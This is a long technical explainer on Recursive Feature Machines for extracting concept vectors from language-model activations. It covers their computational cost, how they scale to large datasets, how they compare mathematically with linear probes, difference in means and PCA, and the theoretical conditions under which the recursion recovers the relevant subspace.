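The entries follow from the sizes of the matrices. Computing the distances between all n² pairs of points takes on the order of n²d operations, since each distance takes d. Solving n linear equations in n unknowns takes on the order of n³. Each of the n gradients is a sum of n vectors of length d, so computing them all takes on the order of n²d. Multiplying one gradient by the d × d matrix M takes d² operations, as does forming one outer product, so doing both for all n gradients takes on the order of nd². Standard methods for finding all eigenvectors of a d × d matrix take on the order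 of d³.

Solving for α, the step that gives kernel methods their reputation for being slow, takes less computation than anything else in the table. The eigendecomposition takes about a thousand times as much. The algorithm needs an eigendecomposition whenever it takes a root of M, and again at the end to extract the concept vectors.

Most of that work is avoidable. Write the n gradients as the rows of a matrix J, with 400 rows and 4,096 columns. Then

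G = (1/n) JᵀJ

and since J has only n rows, G has rank at most n. At least 3,696 of its 4,096 eigenvalues are zero, and computing them is wasted effort. A singular value decomposition of J writes it as J = PSVᵀ, where the columns of P and those of V are at right angles to one another and have length one, and S is diagonal. Substituting this into the formula for G gives

G = V(S²/n)Vᵀ

The columns of V are therefore the eigenvectors of G, and the squared entries of S, divided by n, are the eigenvalues. When n is smaller than d, the decomposition takes about n²d operations, or 7 × 10⁸, roughly a hundredth as many as the full eigendecomposition. It also makes the other two large items unnecessary. Any power Gˢ equals V(S²/n)ˢVᵀ, so a program can multiply a vector by it using only V and S, without ever storing G. A whole round takes a few times n²d operations.

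Difference in means adds up n vectors of length d, which takes about nd operations, or 1.6 million. One efficient round of an RFM takes about n times as many, and a round with the full eigendecomposition takes about 50,000 times as many.

### Under a minute, and what that leaves out

Despite these ratios, the total computation is small. Running ten rounds in each of the 32 layers of a small Llama model, with a full eigendecomposition every round, takes about 3 × 10¹³ operations. A processor that carried out ten trillion operations a second would finish in about three seconds. Real programs run well below a processor's top speed, but even at a tenth of that speed the job would take only about 30 seconds.

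The researchers' own figure is consistent with this. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, their paper on language models, appeared in *Science* in February 2026. UC San Diego's news article about the work, *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, reports that finding the patterns for a concept and steering a model toward it took less than one minute on a single Nvidia A100 graphics processor, with fewer than 500 training examples.

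Running the language model to obtain the activations probably takes more computation than fitting the RFMs. Processing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs roughly 8 × 10⁹ operations per token, in the units used above. For 400 prompts of 50 tokens each, this is 1.6 × 10¹⁴ operations, about five times as many as the 320 rounds need. Every method that works on activations, including difference in means, requires this computation.

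Someone also has to produce the labelled prompts. Beaglehole and colleagues needed as few as 64 for some concepts, but each concept required its own source of text and prompt template. For poetry, they had OpenAI's o1 model write 100 pairs of plain and poetic sentences. For programming languages, they took 300 problems from a public collection and cut each translation off halfway.

Tuning the steering strength takes longer still, because the model has to write complete answers at every candidate value, and those answers have to be judged. To steer between the two Newtons, Beaglehole and colleagues tried strengths from 0.3 to 0.8 in steps of 0.1, each with two choices of layers, for 12 combinations in all. For translation from Python to JavaScript, they tried five strengths on one model and six on another, and had GPT-4o rate the resulting programs. A difference-in-means vector needs the same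 prompts and tuning, so the computing time it saves is a small part of the total effort.

RFMs require one extra computation, a search over their own settings. Trying 100 combinations of bandwidth, penalty and kernel multiplies the fitting time by 100, and Beaglehole and colleagues mention an overhead of that size for xRFM. Difference in means has nothing to tune before the steering stage.

### Large datasets

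As the number of examples, n, grows, it comes to matter far more than the length of the vectors. Doubling n quadruples the size of the similarity table and multiplies the number of operations in the solve by eight. With 100,000 examples, the table has 10¹⁰ entries and occupies 40 gigabytes in single precision (four bytes per number). The solve takes 10¹⁵ operations, about 16 million times as many as with 400 examples.

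Few language-model experiments come near this limit. The largest hallucination dataset in Beaglehole and colleagues' detection tests had about 12,000 training examples, so its table takes up less than 0.6 gigabytes. Tabular datasets often exceed the limit. Radhakrishnan and colleagues solved for α directly up to about 100,000 examples and used an approximate solver beyond that. Their RFMs took 40 minutes on 121 tabular datasets, all but one of which were small enough for the direct method. Neural networks took 5 hours on the same server.

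Fast kernel solvers use two main strategies, which can be combined. Iterative solvers such as EigenPro start from a rough α and repeatedly correct it using the remaining training errors. Each full pass takes on the order of n² operations once the similarities are known, and the solver can compute the similarities in blocks instead of storing the whole table. Plain iterative corrections converge slowly when the table's eigenvalues differ greatly in size, so EigenPro reduces the number of passes by rescaling the problem to even them out, which is called preconditioning. The Nyström method and randomly pivoted Cholesky instead approximate the table from a small number of its columns. With m columns, the approximation stores n × m entries instead of n². For a million examples and 5,000 columns, that is 20 gigabytes instead of 4,000.

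The AGOP can also be approximated by averaging over a random subset of the points, since this changes the average little when there are many points. In experiments on photographs, Radhakrishnan and colleagues averaged over at most 20,000 examples.

xRFM takes another route and divides the data. It first draws a random subset, fits an RFM to it for one round and takes the leading eigenvector v of the AGOP. It then computes the projection v·x for every training point and splits the data at the median into two equal halves. It repeats this within each half until no part has more than about 60,000 points, and finally trains a separate RFM on each part, called a leaf. To make a prediction for a new point, it follows the splits down to one leaf and uses the RFM there.

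With 500,000 examples, four rounds of halving produce 16 leaves of 31,250 examples each. A single similarity table for all the data would need 1,000 gigabytes, while the table for one leaf needs about 4. Solving for all 16 leaves takes 256 times less computation than a single solve on all the data. Because the leaves have a maximum size, the total time to fit them grows in proportion to n. Finding the medians at every level raises the overall growth slightly, to n log n. Prediction time grows with the number of splits that a point passes through, which grows as log n.

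Splitting also lets the relevant subspace differ from one region of the data to another. Beaglehole and colleagues built a target that depends on x₁, x₃ and x₅ when x₀ is positive, and on x₉, x₁₁ and x₁₃ otherwise. A single RFM would treat all seven inputs as relevant. xRFM split on x₀ first, then found the three relevant inputs on each side.

Each leaf is trained on only part of the data, which wastes useful examples if the target has the same form everywhere. A variant meant to reduce this loss averages the predictions of up to eight leaves, giving a leaf more weight the more clearly the point lies on its side of the splits. On seven large regression datasets, averaging lowered the mean error only from 0.3446 to 0.3440 and raised the evaluation time from 77 to 187 seconds. The choice of split direction also made little difference. With the same averaging, splits chosen by the criterion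 used in random forests gave a slightly lower error than AGOP splits, at 0.3411, and PCA splits gave a slightly higher one, at 0.3499. Training took about two hours per dataset with any of these methods.

xRFM had lower error than an ordinary RFM scaled up with EigenPro on five of the seven largest datasets in a tabular benchmark. This comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting, because xRFM could also choose among more kernels and use the diagonal variant.

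If a tree of this kind were used to find concept vectors, each leaf would have its own AGOP and leading eigenvector, so the result would be a set of local directions instead of a single vector to add to the activations. With a few hundred labelled prompts, all the data fit into one leaf, and xRFM reduces to an ordinary RFM with more settings to tune.

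## How do its directions differ from those of probes, difference in means and PCA?

An RFM whose predictor is linear and has a single output returns the same direction as a linear probe. The gradient of f(x) = w·x is w at every point, so the average of the outer products is

G = wwᵀ

The only non-zero eigenvalue of wwᵀ is the squared length of w, and its eigenvector is w rescaled to length one. *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy, 2024) derives a more general formula, ZᵀZ, for linear predictors whose input is a matrix. When the input has one row, this formula reduces to wwᵀ.

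After the first update, M gives zero weight to every direction at right angles to w, so later regressions can change the length of w but not its direction. The diagonal variant is an exception because it keeps only the squared weight of each input, so the next regression favours inputs that already have large weights. Radhakrishnan and colleagues show that this amounts to a classical algorithm for finding sparse solutions, in which most weights are zero.

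If a full RFM finds a better direction than a linear probe with the same data and penalty, the gain must come from a nonlinear predictor, from several outputs, or from a relevant subspace with more than one dimension. Beaglehole and colleagues also say RFMs are most useful when the target varies nonlinearly along the relevant directions or depends on more than one of them.

The number of outputs matters even for a linear predictor. If W holds one row of weights per output, then G = WᵀW, which can have as many non-zero eigenvalues as there are outputs. Directions that many outputs share get more weight in the next round, so the fitted weights can rotate toward them. Cheng, Kiani and colleagues (2026) analyse this case with noisy labels and a ridge penalty in *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines*.

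### Two classes with the same covariance

Suppose that activations with a concept are normally distributed around a mean μ₁, activations without it around μ₀, and both classes have the same covariance matrix Σ. Write Δμ for μ₁ − μ₀. With enough data, difference in means returns Δμ. The best possible classifier is linear, and its direction is

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

which *Classification of high-dimensional data with spiked covariance matrix structure* (2021) calls the Bayes direction. A logistic probe approaches the same direction, as Sadeghi and Becker note.

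The direction of the RFM follows from a short derivation. In this setting the probability that an activation x belongs to the class with the concept is p(x) = σ(w·x + b), where b is a constant and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. Its gradient is p(1 − p)w, which changes in length from point to point but always lies along w. Hence

G = E[p²(1 − p)²] wwᵀ

and the leading eigenvector is Σ⁻¹Δμ again. An RFM that learns the class probabilities accurately therefore agrees with the probes and not with difference in means.

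For a two-dimensional example, suppose Δμ = (1, 0) and, within each class, both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Difference in means gives the direction (1, 0), while the probe and the RFM give (1, −0.9), about 42 degrees away.

The second coordinate has the same average in both classes, so difference in means gives it no weight. But within each class it rises and falls with the first coordinate, so subtracting 0.9 times the second coordinate from the first removes most of the first's random variation. The gap between the class means stays at 1, while the standard deviation of the score drops from 1 to 0.44. With equally large classes and a threshold halfway between the means, accuracy rises from 69% to 87%. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) describes the same correction as whitening the activations, which rescales them to be uncorrelated with variance 1, and then projecting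 them onto the difference in means.

The ordinary angle can understate such a disagreement. The cosine of 42 degrees is 0.74, but within each class the two scores have a correlation of only 0.44. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) uses a cosine that takes the covariance into account, which here equals this correlation. The same number gives the loss in separation between the classes. Their means are 2.3 standard deviations apart along the best direction, but only 0.44 × 2.3 ≈ 1 standard deviation apart along difference in means.

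In Sadeghi and Becker's formula, multiplying Σ⁻¹Δμ by the covariance of all the activations gives a multiple of Δμ. The probe's weights are used to detect the concept, whereas Δμ describes how the activations differ when the concept is present. In the example, adding (1, −0.9) to an activation would lower the second coordinate, although texts with the concept do not have lower values there. This is one reason a direction that detects a concept well might steer poorly.

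Real activations only approximately satisfy the assumption of equal covariances. If the classes have different covariances Σ₁ and Σ₀, the log-odds are quadratic in x, and their gradient contains the term (Σ₀⁻¹ − Σ₁⁻¹)x. The gradient's direction then varies with x, so G can have several non-zero eigenvalues, and an RFM can find directions that a linear probe misses.

### How a ridge penalty changes a probe

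With 400 examples and 4,096 dimensions, the estimated covariance has no inverse, so Σ⁻¹Δμ cannot be computed. A penalty on large weights solves this problem but also changes the direction.

Suppose ridge regression minimizes the average squared error plus λ times the squared length of w, with an intercept or with centred activations and labels. Its weights are then proportional to

(Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ

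where Σ_W is the average covariance within the classes. To derive this, start from the usual ridge formula, which contains the covariance of all the activations. That matrix is Σ_W plus a multiple of ΔμΔμᵀ, and the extra term affects only the length of the solution. The result is the same formula that Sadeghi and Becker used for their series of directions between a discriminant and the difference in means, so their series is also a series of ridge probes.

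When λ is much larger than the variances, the inverse is close to I/λ, so the direction is close to the difference in means, Δμ. In the two-dimensional example, the weights are proportional to (1 + λ, −0.9). Their angle to Δμ is 42 degrees without a penalty, 24 degrees at λ = 1 and 5 degrees at λ = 9. A heavily penalized logistic probe also gives a direction close to Δμ when the classes are balanced.

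*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) attributes the effect to variance. To use a direction along which the activations vary little, a probe must give it a large weight, which the penalty discourages. Heavily penalized probes therefore rely more on high-variance directions. In the example, the low-variance direction is (1, −1), which helps the probe cancel noise.

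The effect of a penalty depends on the model. Sadeghi and Becker report that the average within-class variance per dimension was about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. A penalty of λ = 1 would be 100 times the variance in the Llama model, so the probe's direction would be nearly the difference in means. In the Gemma model, the same penalty would be negligible. Comparisons between a linear probe and another method can therefore depend on how experimenters chose the penalty. Beaglehole and colleagues searched eleven values from 0 to 10,000 for linear regression. For logistic regression, they used the scikit-learn library's default settings, which include a fixed penalty.

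The intercept also affects the direction. Beaglehole and colleagues left it out when extracting concept vectors because including it made the vectors less effective for steering. Without an intercept or centring, a heavily penalized linear regression has weights proportional to the sum of yᵢxᵢ. If the labels are +1 and −1 in equal numbers, this sum is a multiple of Δμ. If the labels are 1 and 0, it is a multiple of the positive class's mean, which mostly reflects what all the activations have in common.

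At the other extreme, with a very small penalty and few examples, ridge regression approaches the part of Δμ that is perpendicular to all the differences within each class, rather than Σ⁻¹Δμ, according to Sadeghi and Becker. Every training example in a class has the same score along that direction, so the training labels look perfectly predictable, but the scores of new examples will vary within each class. *Probing the Probes* (2025) explains that an unpenalized logistic probe instead approaches the direction with the widest gap between the classes. Its weights would grow without limit if training continued, so only their direction is meaningful.

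The kernel predictor in an RFM can also move toward the difference in means. This happens with a Gaussian kernel when the bandwidth is very large, the ridge penalty is heavy, and there are equal numbers of labels +1 and −1. Each coefficient αᵢ is then nearly proportional to yᵢ, and the kernel is nearly a quadratic function of distance. The quadratic terms in the new point cancel because the labels sum to zero, leaving a linear predictor with weights proportional to Δμ. In the shared-covariance example, an RFM therefore agrees with the probes when it fits accurately, but not at every setting. Beaglehole and colleagues searched bandwidths up to 1,000 and penalties up to 10, which may include settings close to this limit, depending on the scale of the activations.

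### What PCA responds to

Ordinary PCA ignores the labels, so it can miss a concept entirely. *Fresh in memory* (2025) gives an example from language models fine-tuned on one dataset and then on another. A linear probe could tell from the activations which dataset a text's subject came from, but the two groups overlapped completely on a plot of the first two principal components. The first ten components together explained less than 30% of the variance, and the difference between the groups lay in directions with little variance.

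Computing PCA on the differences between paired texts' activations is meant to reduce this problem. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that if both texts in a pair have the same topic and format, subtracting one activation from the other cancels what they share. When the texts are matched more closely, more of the remaining variation comes from the concept.

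With pairs drawn at random there is no such benefit. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, formed their pairs this way. In the shared-covariance setting, PCA on such pairs returns the leading eigenvector of

ΔμΔμᵀ + 2Σ

because each difference combines the random variation of two independent texts. For the two-dimensional example this gives about (1, 0.76), which is 37 degrees from the difference in means and 79 degrees from the probe. PCA turns toward the direction with the most noise, whereas the probe turns away from it. Accuracy along the PCA direction is about 61%, compared with 69% for difference in means. If matching removed nine-tenths of the variance in the pair differences, PCA would be only 10 degrees from the difference in means.

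*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes a version of PCA that subtracts the mean from the pair differences before finding the first component. If every difference runs from a text without the concept to one with it, that mean is Δμ, and subtracting it removes the signal. Flipping the signs of the differences at random, as Beaglehole and colleagues do, avoids this because the flipped differences already average about zero.

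### Labels that depend on a product

Now let x₁ and x₂ be independent standard normal variables, and let the label be +1 when they have the same sign and −1 when they have opposite signs. A third coordinate, x₃, is irrelevant to the label. All the linear methods fail on this example.

- Difference in means: replacing (x₁, x₂) by (−x₁, −x₂) leaves the label unchanged, so both class means are zero, and Δμ = 0.
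- Linear probes: neither coordinate is correlated with the label, so the best weights in linear regression are zero. The best weights in logistic regression are zero too.
- PCA: the covariance matrix of the data is the identity, so no direction stands out. Taking differences between random pairs from the two classes does not help. Within the positive class x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.64 and within the negative class −0.64, and these cancel in the covariance of the differences.

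An RFM can succeed because its predictor can be nonlinear. The label jumps between values, so it has no useful gradient, but a smooth fit to it, such as a steep S-shaped function of x₁x₂, has one. The AGOP of this fit gives x₁ and x₂ equal weight and x₃ none, like the AGOP of x₁x₂ itself.

For normally distributed inputs, the weights of the best linear fit equal the average gradient (Stein's lemma), so slopes of opposite sign cancel in a linear probe but not in the AGOP.

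In practice, none of the linear methods returns exactly zero. With 200 examples per class, each entry of the difference in means would typically be about 0.1 away from zero by chance. Rescaling the vector to length one removes the information about its original size, so only its accuracy on new examples shows that it is noise. That accuracy would be about 50% with a threshold halfway between the class means.

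A method can also find the right plane without finding a usable concept vector. Every weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ is uncorrelated with the label. A threshold on x₁ alone predicts the label no better than chance. A threshold on x₁ + x₂ does a little better, because large sums mostly come from two positive values, but it is right at most about 62.5% of the time. Beaglehole and colleagues train a second predictor on the projections, and it would have to be nonlinear to predict these labels accurately. Steering is harder still, because no fixed vector in this plane can steer every point toward the same class. For example, raising x₁ moves a point toward the positive class if x₂ is positive and toward the negative class if x₂ is negative.

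Difference in means also has nonlinear versions. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) considers applying a nonlinear map to the activations before subtracting the class means. If the map included the product x₁x₂, the means would differ. But their difference would be a vector in the new space, and turning it into a change in the original activations would take another step.

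### What each method needs and returns

| Method | Training data | Result | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | two groups of texts | one direction | points from texts without the concept to texts with it |
| PCA on differences | pairs of texts, one with the concept and one without | ranked directions | arbitrary |
| Linear regression | binary or graded labels | one direction per output | follows the labels |
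| Logistic regression | binary labels, or graded labels between 0 and 1 | one direction for two classes | follows the labels |
| RFM | binary or graded labels, or several classes | ranked directions | arbitrary |

PCA and difference in means both require labels showing which texts contain the concept, although Beaglehole and colleagues describe them as unsupervised. Neither method fits a predictor to those labels. PCA also requires equal numbers of texts with and without the concept, so when the groups were unequal, Beaglehole and colleagues repeated examples from the smaller one to complete the pairs.

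Some concepts, such as sentiment, come in degrees. To find a direction for sentiment, Beaglehole and colleagues trained an RFM to predict Amazon customers' ratings from 1 to 5. They present the ability to use graded labels as an advantage over logistic regression, PCA and difference in means. But linear regression can also use such ratings, and so can logistic regression if they are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Davarmanesh and colleagues point out that all three predictors are easy to adapt to graded labels. Their own labels measure the attention from a token to an instruction at the start of the prompt, which they use to estimate how active the concept is. Difference in means also has a natural graded version, the covariance between the activations and the labels. A heavily penalized linear regression approaches the same direction.

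Difference in means can also be extended to several classes. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for concepts with more than two values, stacks the differences between every pair of class means in a matrix and keeps the matrix's leading singular directions. Like an RFM, this returns a subspace, but it can only find directions along which the class means differ, so it would still miss the product x₁x₂.

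Researchers must choose how many directions to keep. For detection, Beaglehole and colleagues used one to three eigenvectors on two-class datasets and six on a six-class dataset. For steering, they used only the first. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) averages the scores of the top five. Because the eigenvectors of G are orthogonal, the second may not represent a separate concept, even when together they span the correct subspace.

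Researchers usually choose an eigenvector's sign so that its projections correlate positively with the labels. This works when the concept becomes steadily stronger along the direction. For the product labels, x₁ is uncorrelated with the label, so the sign would depend on sampling noise.

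## When does the recursion provably find the relevant subspace, and when does it not?

Repeating the fit helps because a predictor can respond to the relevant inputs well before it predicts accurately. A rough first fit gives those inputs more weight in M, which makes the next fit easier.

Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions*, illustrate this with inputs of 200 numbers, each +1 or −1 at random, and the target

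f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂x₃

An ordinary kernel treats all coordinates alike, so it has to allow for every product of three coordinates, of which there are about 1.3 million. Its error was still large with d² = 40,000 examples. The linear part is much easier to learn. With only d^0.6 examples, or about 24, the fitted function had its largest average squared slopes along the first three coordinates. Once M gives those three most of the weight, the kernel effectively works in three dimensions, where there is only one product of three different coordinates and a few examples are enough to learn it.

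The same mechanism can also fail when the first fit has no slope along a relevant direction, because the update then shrinks that direction together with the irrelevant ones. Tomàs and colleagues, for example, report failures on modular arithmetic. A theorem about RFMs therefore has to show that the early fits capture enough signal, and each existing theorem does so for one kind of predictor, input and target.

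### Linear predictors and low-rank matrices

The theory is most complete for linear RFMs. Radhakrishnan and colleagues study recovering an unknown matrix Y of low rank r, meaning that all its rows are linear combinations of the same r rows. Each training example gives one weighted sum of Y's entries. In matrix completion, this sum is a single entry, such as one viewer's rating of one film. The relevant subspace is the span of Y's rows.

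In each round the algorithm finds the matrix Z that fits all the measurements and has the smallest value of

tr(Z M⁻¹ Zᵀ)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. It then sets M = (ZᵀZ)ˢ, since ZᵀZ is the AGOP of this predictor. Directions with a large weight in M cost little, so the next Z makes more use of them.

Suppose that Y has rows (1, 2) and (2, ?), and that s = 1. With M = I, the cheapest value for the missing entry is 0. The update gives M the rows

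(5, 2)
(2, 4)

In the next round, the objective for filling in x is proportional to 5x² − 8x + 16, which is smallest at x = 0.8. The following rounds give 1.44, 1.95 and 2.36, each closing a fifth of the remaining distance to 4. At x = 4 the second row is exactly twice the first, so the matrix has rank one. As x approaches 4, the leading eigenvector of M turns from (0.79, 0.62) toward (0.45, 0.89), the direction of the row (1, 2).

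The power s determines what the recursion minimizes. Radhakrishnan and colleagues add a small constant ε to the eigenvalues of ZᵀZ before taking the power. They prove that the fixed points, the matrices that another round leaves unchanged, are critical points of a penalty on Z's singular values. These values measure the strength of a matrix along its principal directions, and the number of non-zero ones is its rank. As ε shrinks to zero, the penalty for s = 1/2 becomes the sum of the singular values, called the nuclear norm, which is a standard substitute for the rank. For s = 1 it becomes the sum of their logarithms, which rewards small singular values more strongly. (The exponent α in the paper equals s/2.)

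The choice matters even in the two-by-two example. The nuclear norm is smallest at x = 1, so the recursion with s = 1/2 would set x = 1, which gives a matrix of rank two.

With these powers, the linear RFM is a rewritten form of iteratively reweighted least squares, a classical family of algorithms. These algorithms solve a series of weighted least-squares problems, computing each set of weights from the previous solution. Existing convergence proofs for that family therefore apply to linear RFMs with s between 1/2 and 1.

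Convergence alone does not guarantee that the limit is Y. Minimizing the nuclear norm recovers a low-rank matrix under known conditions on the measurements. But for matrix completion with ε = 0, Radhakrishnan and colleagues only conjecture that the recursion finds Y with high probability. The conjecture assumes that enough entries are known and, as is standard, that Y's information is spread over many entries.

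In their experiments, the best power s depended on the problem. For matrix completion on matrices of up to 200 × 200, s = 1 needed the fewest known entries, sometimes thousands fewer than nuclear-norm minimization. For sparse linear regression, s = 1/2 worked best.

### Noise and repeated use of the same data

Real labels contain noise, and an RFM reuses the same examples in every round, so an early error could grow. Cheng and colleagues rule this out for linear RFMs with several outputs, assuming that y = Ex + ξ, where E is a low-rank d × d matrix and ξ is noise. They also assume that the entries of x are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, and that large values are about as rare as under a normal distribution. The fit uses a ridge penalty λ, and the update uses s = 1/2 and adds ε to the eigenvalues of the AGOP.

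With unlimited data, the recursion acts on each singular direction of E separately. If a direction has singular value σ in E and weight m in M, one round computes

f = σm/(m + λ), and then replaces m by √(f² + ε)

where f is the fitted strength along that direction. Every m starts at 1. For an irrelevant direction σ = 0, so its weight drops to √ε immediately and stays there. The first update therefore identifies the relevant subspace exactly, and later rounds only change the weights within it.

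Those later changes do not always help. Cheng and colleagues use λ = 0.3 and ε = 0.04 in some of their simulations. With these values, irrelevant directions have weight 0.2. A strong direction with σ = 1 has weight 0.79 after one round and settles near 0.74. A weak direction with σ = 0.3 has weight 0.31 after one round but settles near 0.24, so it becomes harder to distinguish from the irrelevant ones.

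With n examples, the error in M^(1/2) is at most

C √((d + log(1/η))/n)

in every direction and in all rounds at once, with probability at least 1 − η. For a fixed η this is of order √(d/n), so halving the error takes four times as many examples. The constant C depends on λ, ε, the noise, and the size and rank of E, but not on the number of rounds. The result also requires n to be at least a constant multiple of d + log(1/η).

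The error stays bounded because, after the first few rounds, each update shrinks the error from earlier rounds. Near the end, the proof bounds the shrinkage factor by λ/(λ + √ε), which is 0.6 for the values above. If every round keeps at most 60% of the old error and adds at most e, the total error cannot settle above e/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5e.

An accurate M gives accurate eigenvectors only if the error is small compared with the gap between relevant and irrelevant weights. For the weak direction above, the gap in M^(1/2) is 0.11 after one round and 0.04 after the last round. Since the error bound is the same in every round, it is more useful for finding this direction after one round than after many.

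Cheng and colleagues also ran the algorithm on about a billion examples of web text with 20,000 input coordinates. These inputs were correlated and dependent, yet the error again fell roughly as 1/√n. They measured the error against a run on a much larger sample, so the experiment tests stability but cannot show that the directions were right. When the inputs are correlated, M can rotate between rounds as well as change its weights, and the proof does not cover this rotation.

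### Sparse functions

Kernel RFMs are harder to analyse because the gradient of a kernel predictor changes from point to point. Zhu and colleagues simplify the problem by keeping one weight per coordinate and assuming the target depends on only a few coordinates. In their main theorems, the input coordinates are independent and each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the target is a polynomial of fixed degree.

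Suppose n = d^(p+δ), where p is a whole number and δ is between 0 and 1. Earlier work showed that kernel ridge regression then learns the target's terms of degree up to p and essentially nothing else. Zhu and colleagues prove that the fitted function's average squared slope along each coordinate approaches that of the target's low-degree part. If this part contains all the relevant coordinates, the second round learns the whole target as d grows.

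A target such as x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ is harder because x₃ and x₄ do not appear in its linear part. The first round finds only x₁ and x₂. Raising their weights leaves x₃ as the only unknown factor in x₁x₂x₃, so later rounds can find x₃ and then x₄.

Leap complexity describes which targets have such a staircase. It is the largest number of new variables that any term introduces when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for a target of leap complexity k, a fixed number of rounds is enough if each round uses somewhat more than d^(k−1/2) examples.

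| Target | Leap complexity | Examples per round, reweighted kernel | Examples, ordinary kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | d^0.5 | d³ |
| x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 1 | d^0.5 | d⁴ |
| x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 2 | d^1.5 | d⁴ |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | d^3.5 | d⁴ |

The entries give growth rates without constants. Reweighting saves little on the last target because it has no lower-order term to start from.

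The exponent k − 1/2 comes from comparing the average squared slopes along relevant and irrelevant coordinates. With fewer than d^k examples, the fit greatly underestimates the terms of degree k, and the average squared slopes they produce shrink by a factor of about (n/d^k)². Along an irrelevant coordinate, the average squared slope is at most of order 1/d. The relevant coordinates therefore stand out once (n/d^k)² exceeds 1/d, that is, once n exceeds d^(k−1/2).

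In an experiment with d = 500 and the four-variable staircase, about 270 examples per round were enough for the algorithm to find x₃ and x₄ within ten rounds.

Besides using diagonal weights, this algorithm makes three changes to a standard RFM. It draws fresh examples in every round, rescales the weights, and adds a small constant to each so that none can get stuck at zero. Zhu and colleagues consider all three changes essential for the proofs and for their experiments on staircase targets, so the guarantee does not cover an RFM that reuses its data. They conjecture that similar results hold for the full matrix M. When they rotated the staircase target at random in 200 dimensions, a full-matrix version with the same changes gradually learned the four directions, but it needed more examples and about 40 rounds instead of 10.

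### Directions that mix many coordinates

For a single fit, the 2026 paper by Zhu and colleagues covers the full AGOP, with gradients taken at the training points. The target has the form h(Ux), where h is a polynomial and the number of relevant directions, r, stays fixed as d grows. The inputs are again random signs, and n = d^(p+δ). The span of the AGOP's top r eigenvectors approaches the relevant subspace as d grows, under three main conditions.

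- The part of the target with degree up to p must vary along all r directions.
- The kernel must be smooth where two points coincide. Gaussian and polynomial kernels qualify on these inputs, but the Laplace kernel does not, because of its sharp peak.
- No single coordinate may carry too much of the relevant subspace. With inputs of ±1, for instance, x₁² always equals 1, so a target of x₁² would be constant and its direction invisible. The square of an average over many coordinates does vary.

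The condition on degree is stricter here than for sparse functions. The linear part x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is enough to identify three relevant coordinates when each is considered separately, but it gives only one direction in space, (1, 1, 1). Finding two or more directions with this theorem requires p ≥ 2, and therefore more than d² examples. For activations of 4,096 numbers, d² is about 16.8 million.

The theorem covers only one round, but in the experiments RFMs found the subspace well before the prediction error became small, and further rounds improved the predictions.

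### A vanishing share of the trace

Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, reach a more pessimistic result. Their paper proposes a simplified model of how deep networks learn features, called Neural LoFi, and an appendix compares it with RFMs. Proposition 4 in that appendix makes these assumptions:

- The inputs have independent standard normal coordinates.
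- The target is purely quadratic in a fixed number of directions, like x₁x₂.
- The kernel can represent only quadratic functions of this kind, and the ridge penalty can have any value.
- The number of examples grows no faster than d^(2−δ), for some fixed δ > 0.

Under these assumptions, the share of the AGOP's trace in the relevant subspace tends to zero as d grows. The proposition averages the gradient outer products over the whole input distribution, so the cause cannot be too few points in the average.

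The cause is noise in the fit. The fitted predictor is a quadratic function with symmetric matrix Q, and its AGOP is 2Q². Q has about d²/2 distinct entries. With far fewer than d² examples, Q is roughly a multiple of the true matrix plus noise. The noise adds about 1/n per entry to the sum of squared entries, or about d²/(2n) in total, which grows without limit while the true signal stays the same size. Only about d of the entries involve the relevant directions, so nearly all of the noise falls outside the relevant subspace.

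The top eigenvectors of an AGOP can span the relevant subspace even when that subspace contributes only a small share of the trace. Suppose that an AGOP has two relevant eigenvalues of 1 and 4,094 irrelevant ones of 0.01. The top two eigenvectors span the relevant subspace exactly, although it contributes only 2 of the total trace of 42.94, or 4.7%. These numbers are realistic for the proposition's setting. For the target x₁x₂ with d = 4,096 and n = 400,000, and with the AGOP scaled to make the relevant eigenvalues about 1, the others average about d/n ≈ 0.01.

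The relevant directions' share of the trace matters for prediction in the next round. If all inputs have variance 1, it equals those directions' share of the average squared distance between points. In the example, setting M = G would raise that share from 0.05%, its value when M = I, to 5%. The kernel would still be poor, because irrelevant directions would contribute the other 95%. Someone who wants only a concept vector can take the leading eigenvectors and ignore the rest.

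Dandi and colleagues do not settle whether the leading eigenvectors are right. Their proof bounds the total size of the remaining error in Q, which is too coarse to control a single direction. But another result in the same appendix suggests that they often are. For this target, Neural LoFi skips the predictor and takes the leading eigenvectors of

C = (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ

These recover the relevant subspace once n is much larger than d log d (about 34,000 for d = 4,096). With a very heavy ridge penalty, the kernel coefficients α become proportional to the labels, and Q becomes proportional to C apart from a small multiple of the identity matrix. In that limit the AGOP's leading eigenvectors are also correct, even as its trace share tends to zero. Whether they are correct under lighter penalties is an open question.

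The sparse-function theorem supports the same conclusion. When the target function is x₁x₂, the inputs are random signs, and the number of examples is between d^1.5 and d², each relevant coordinate gets a larger weight than any irrelevant one.

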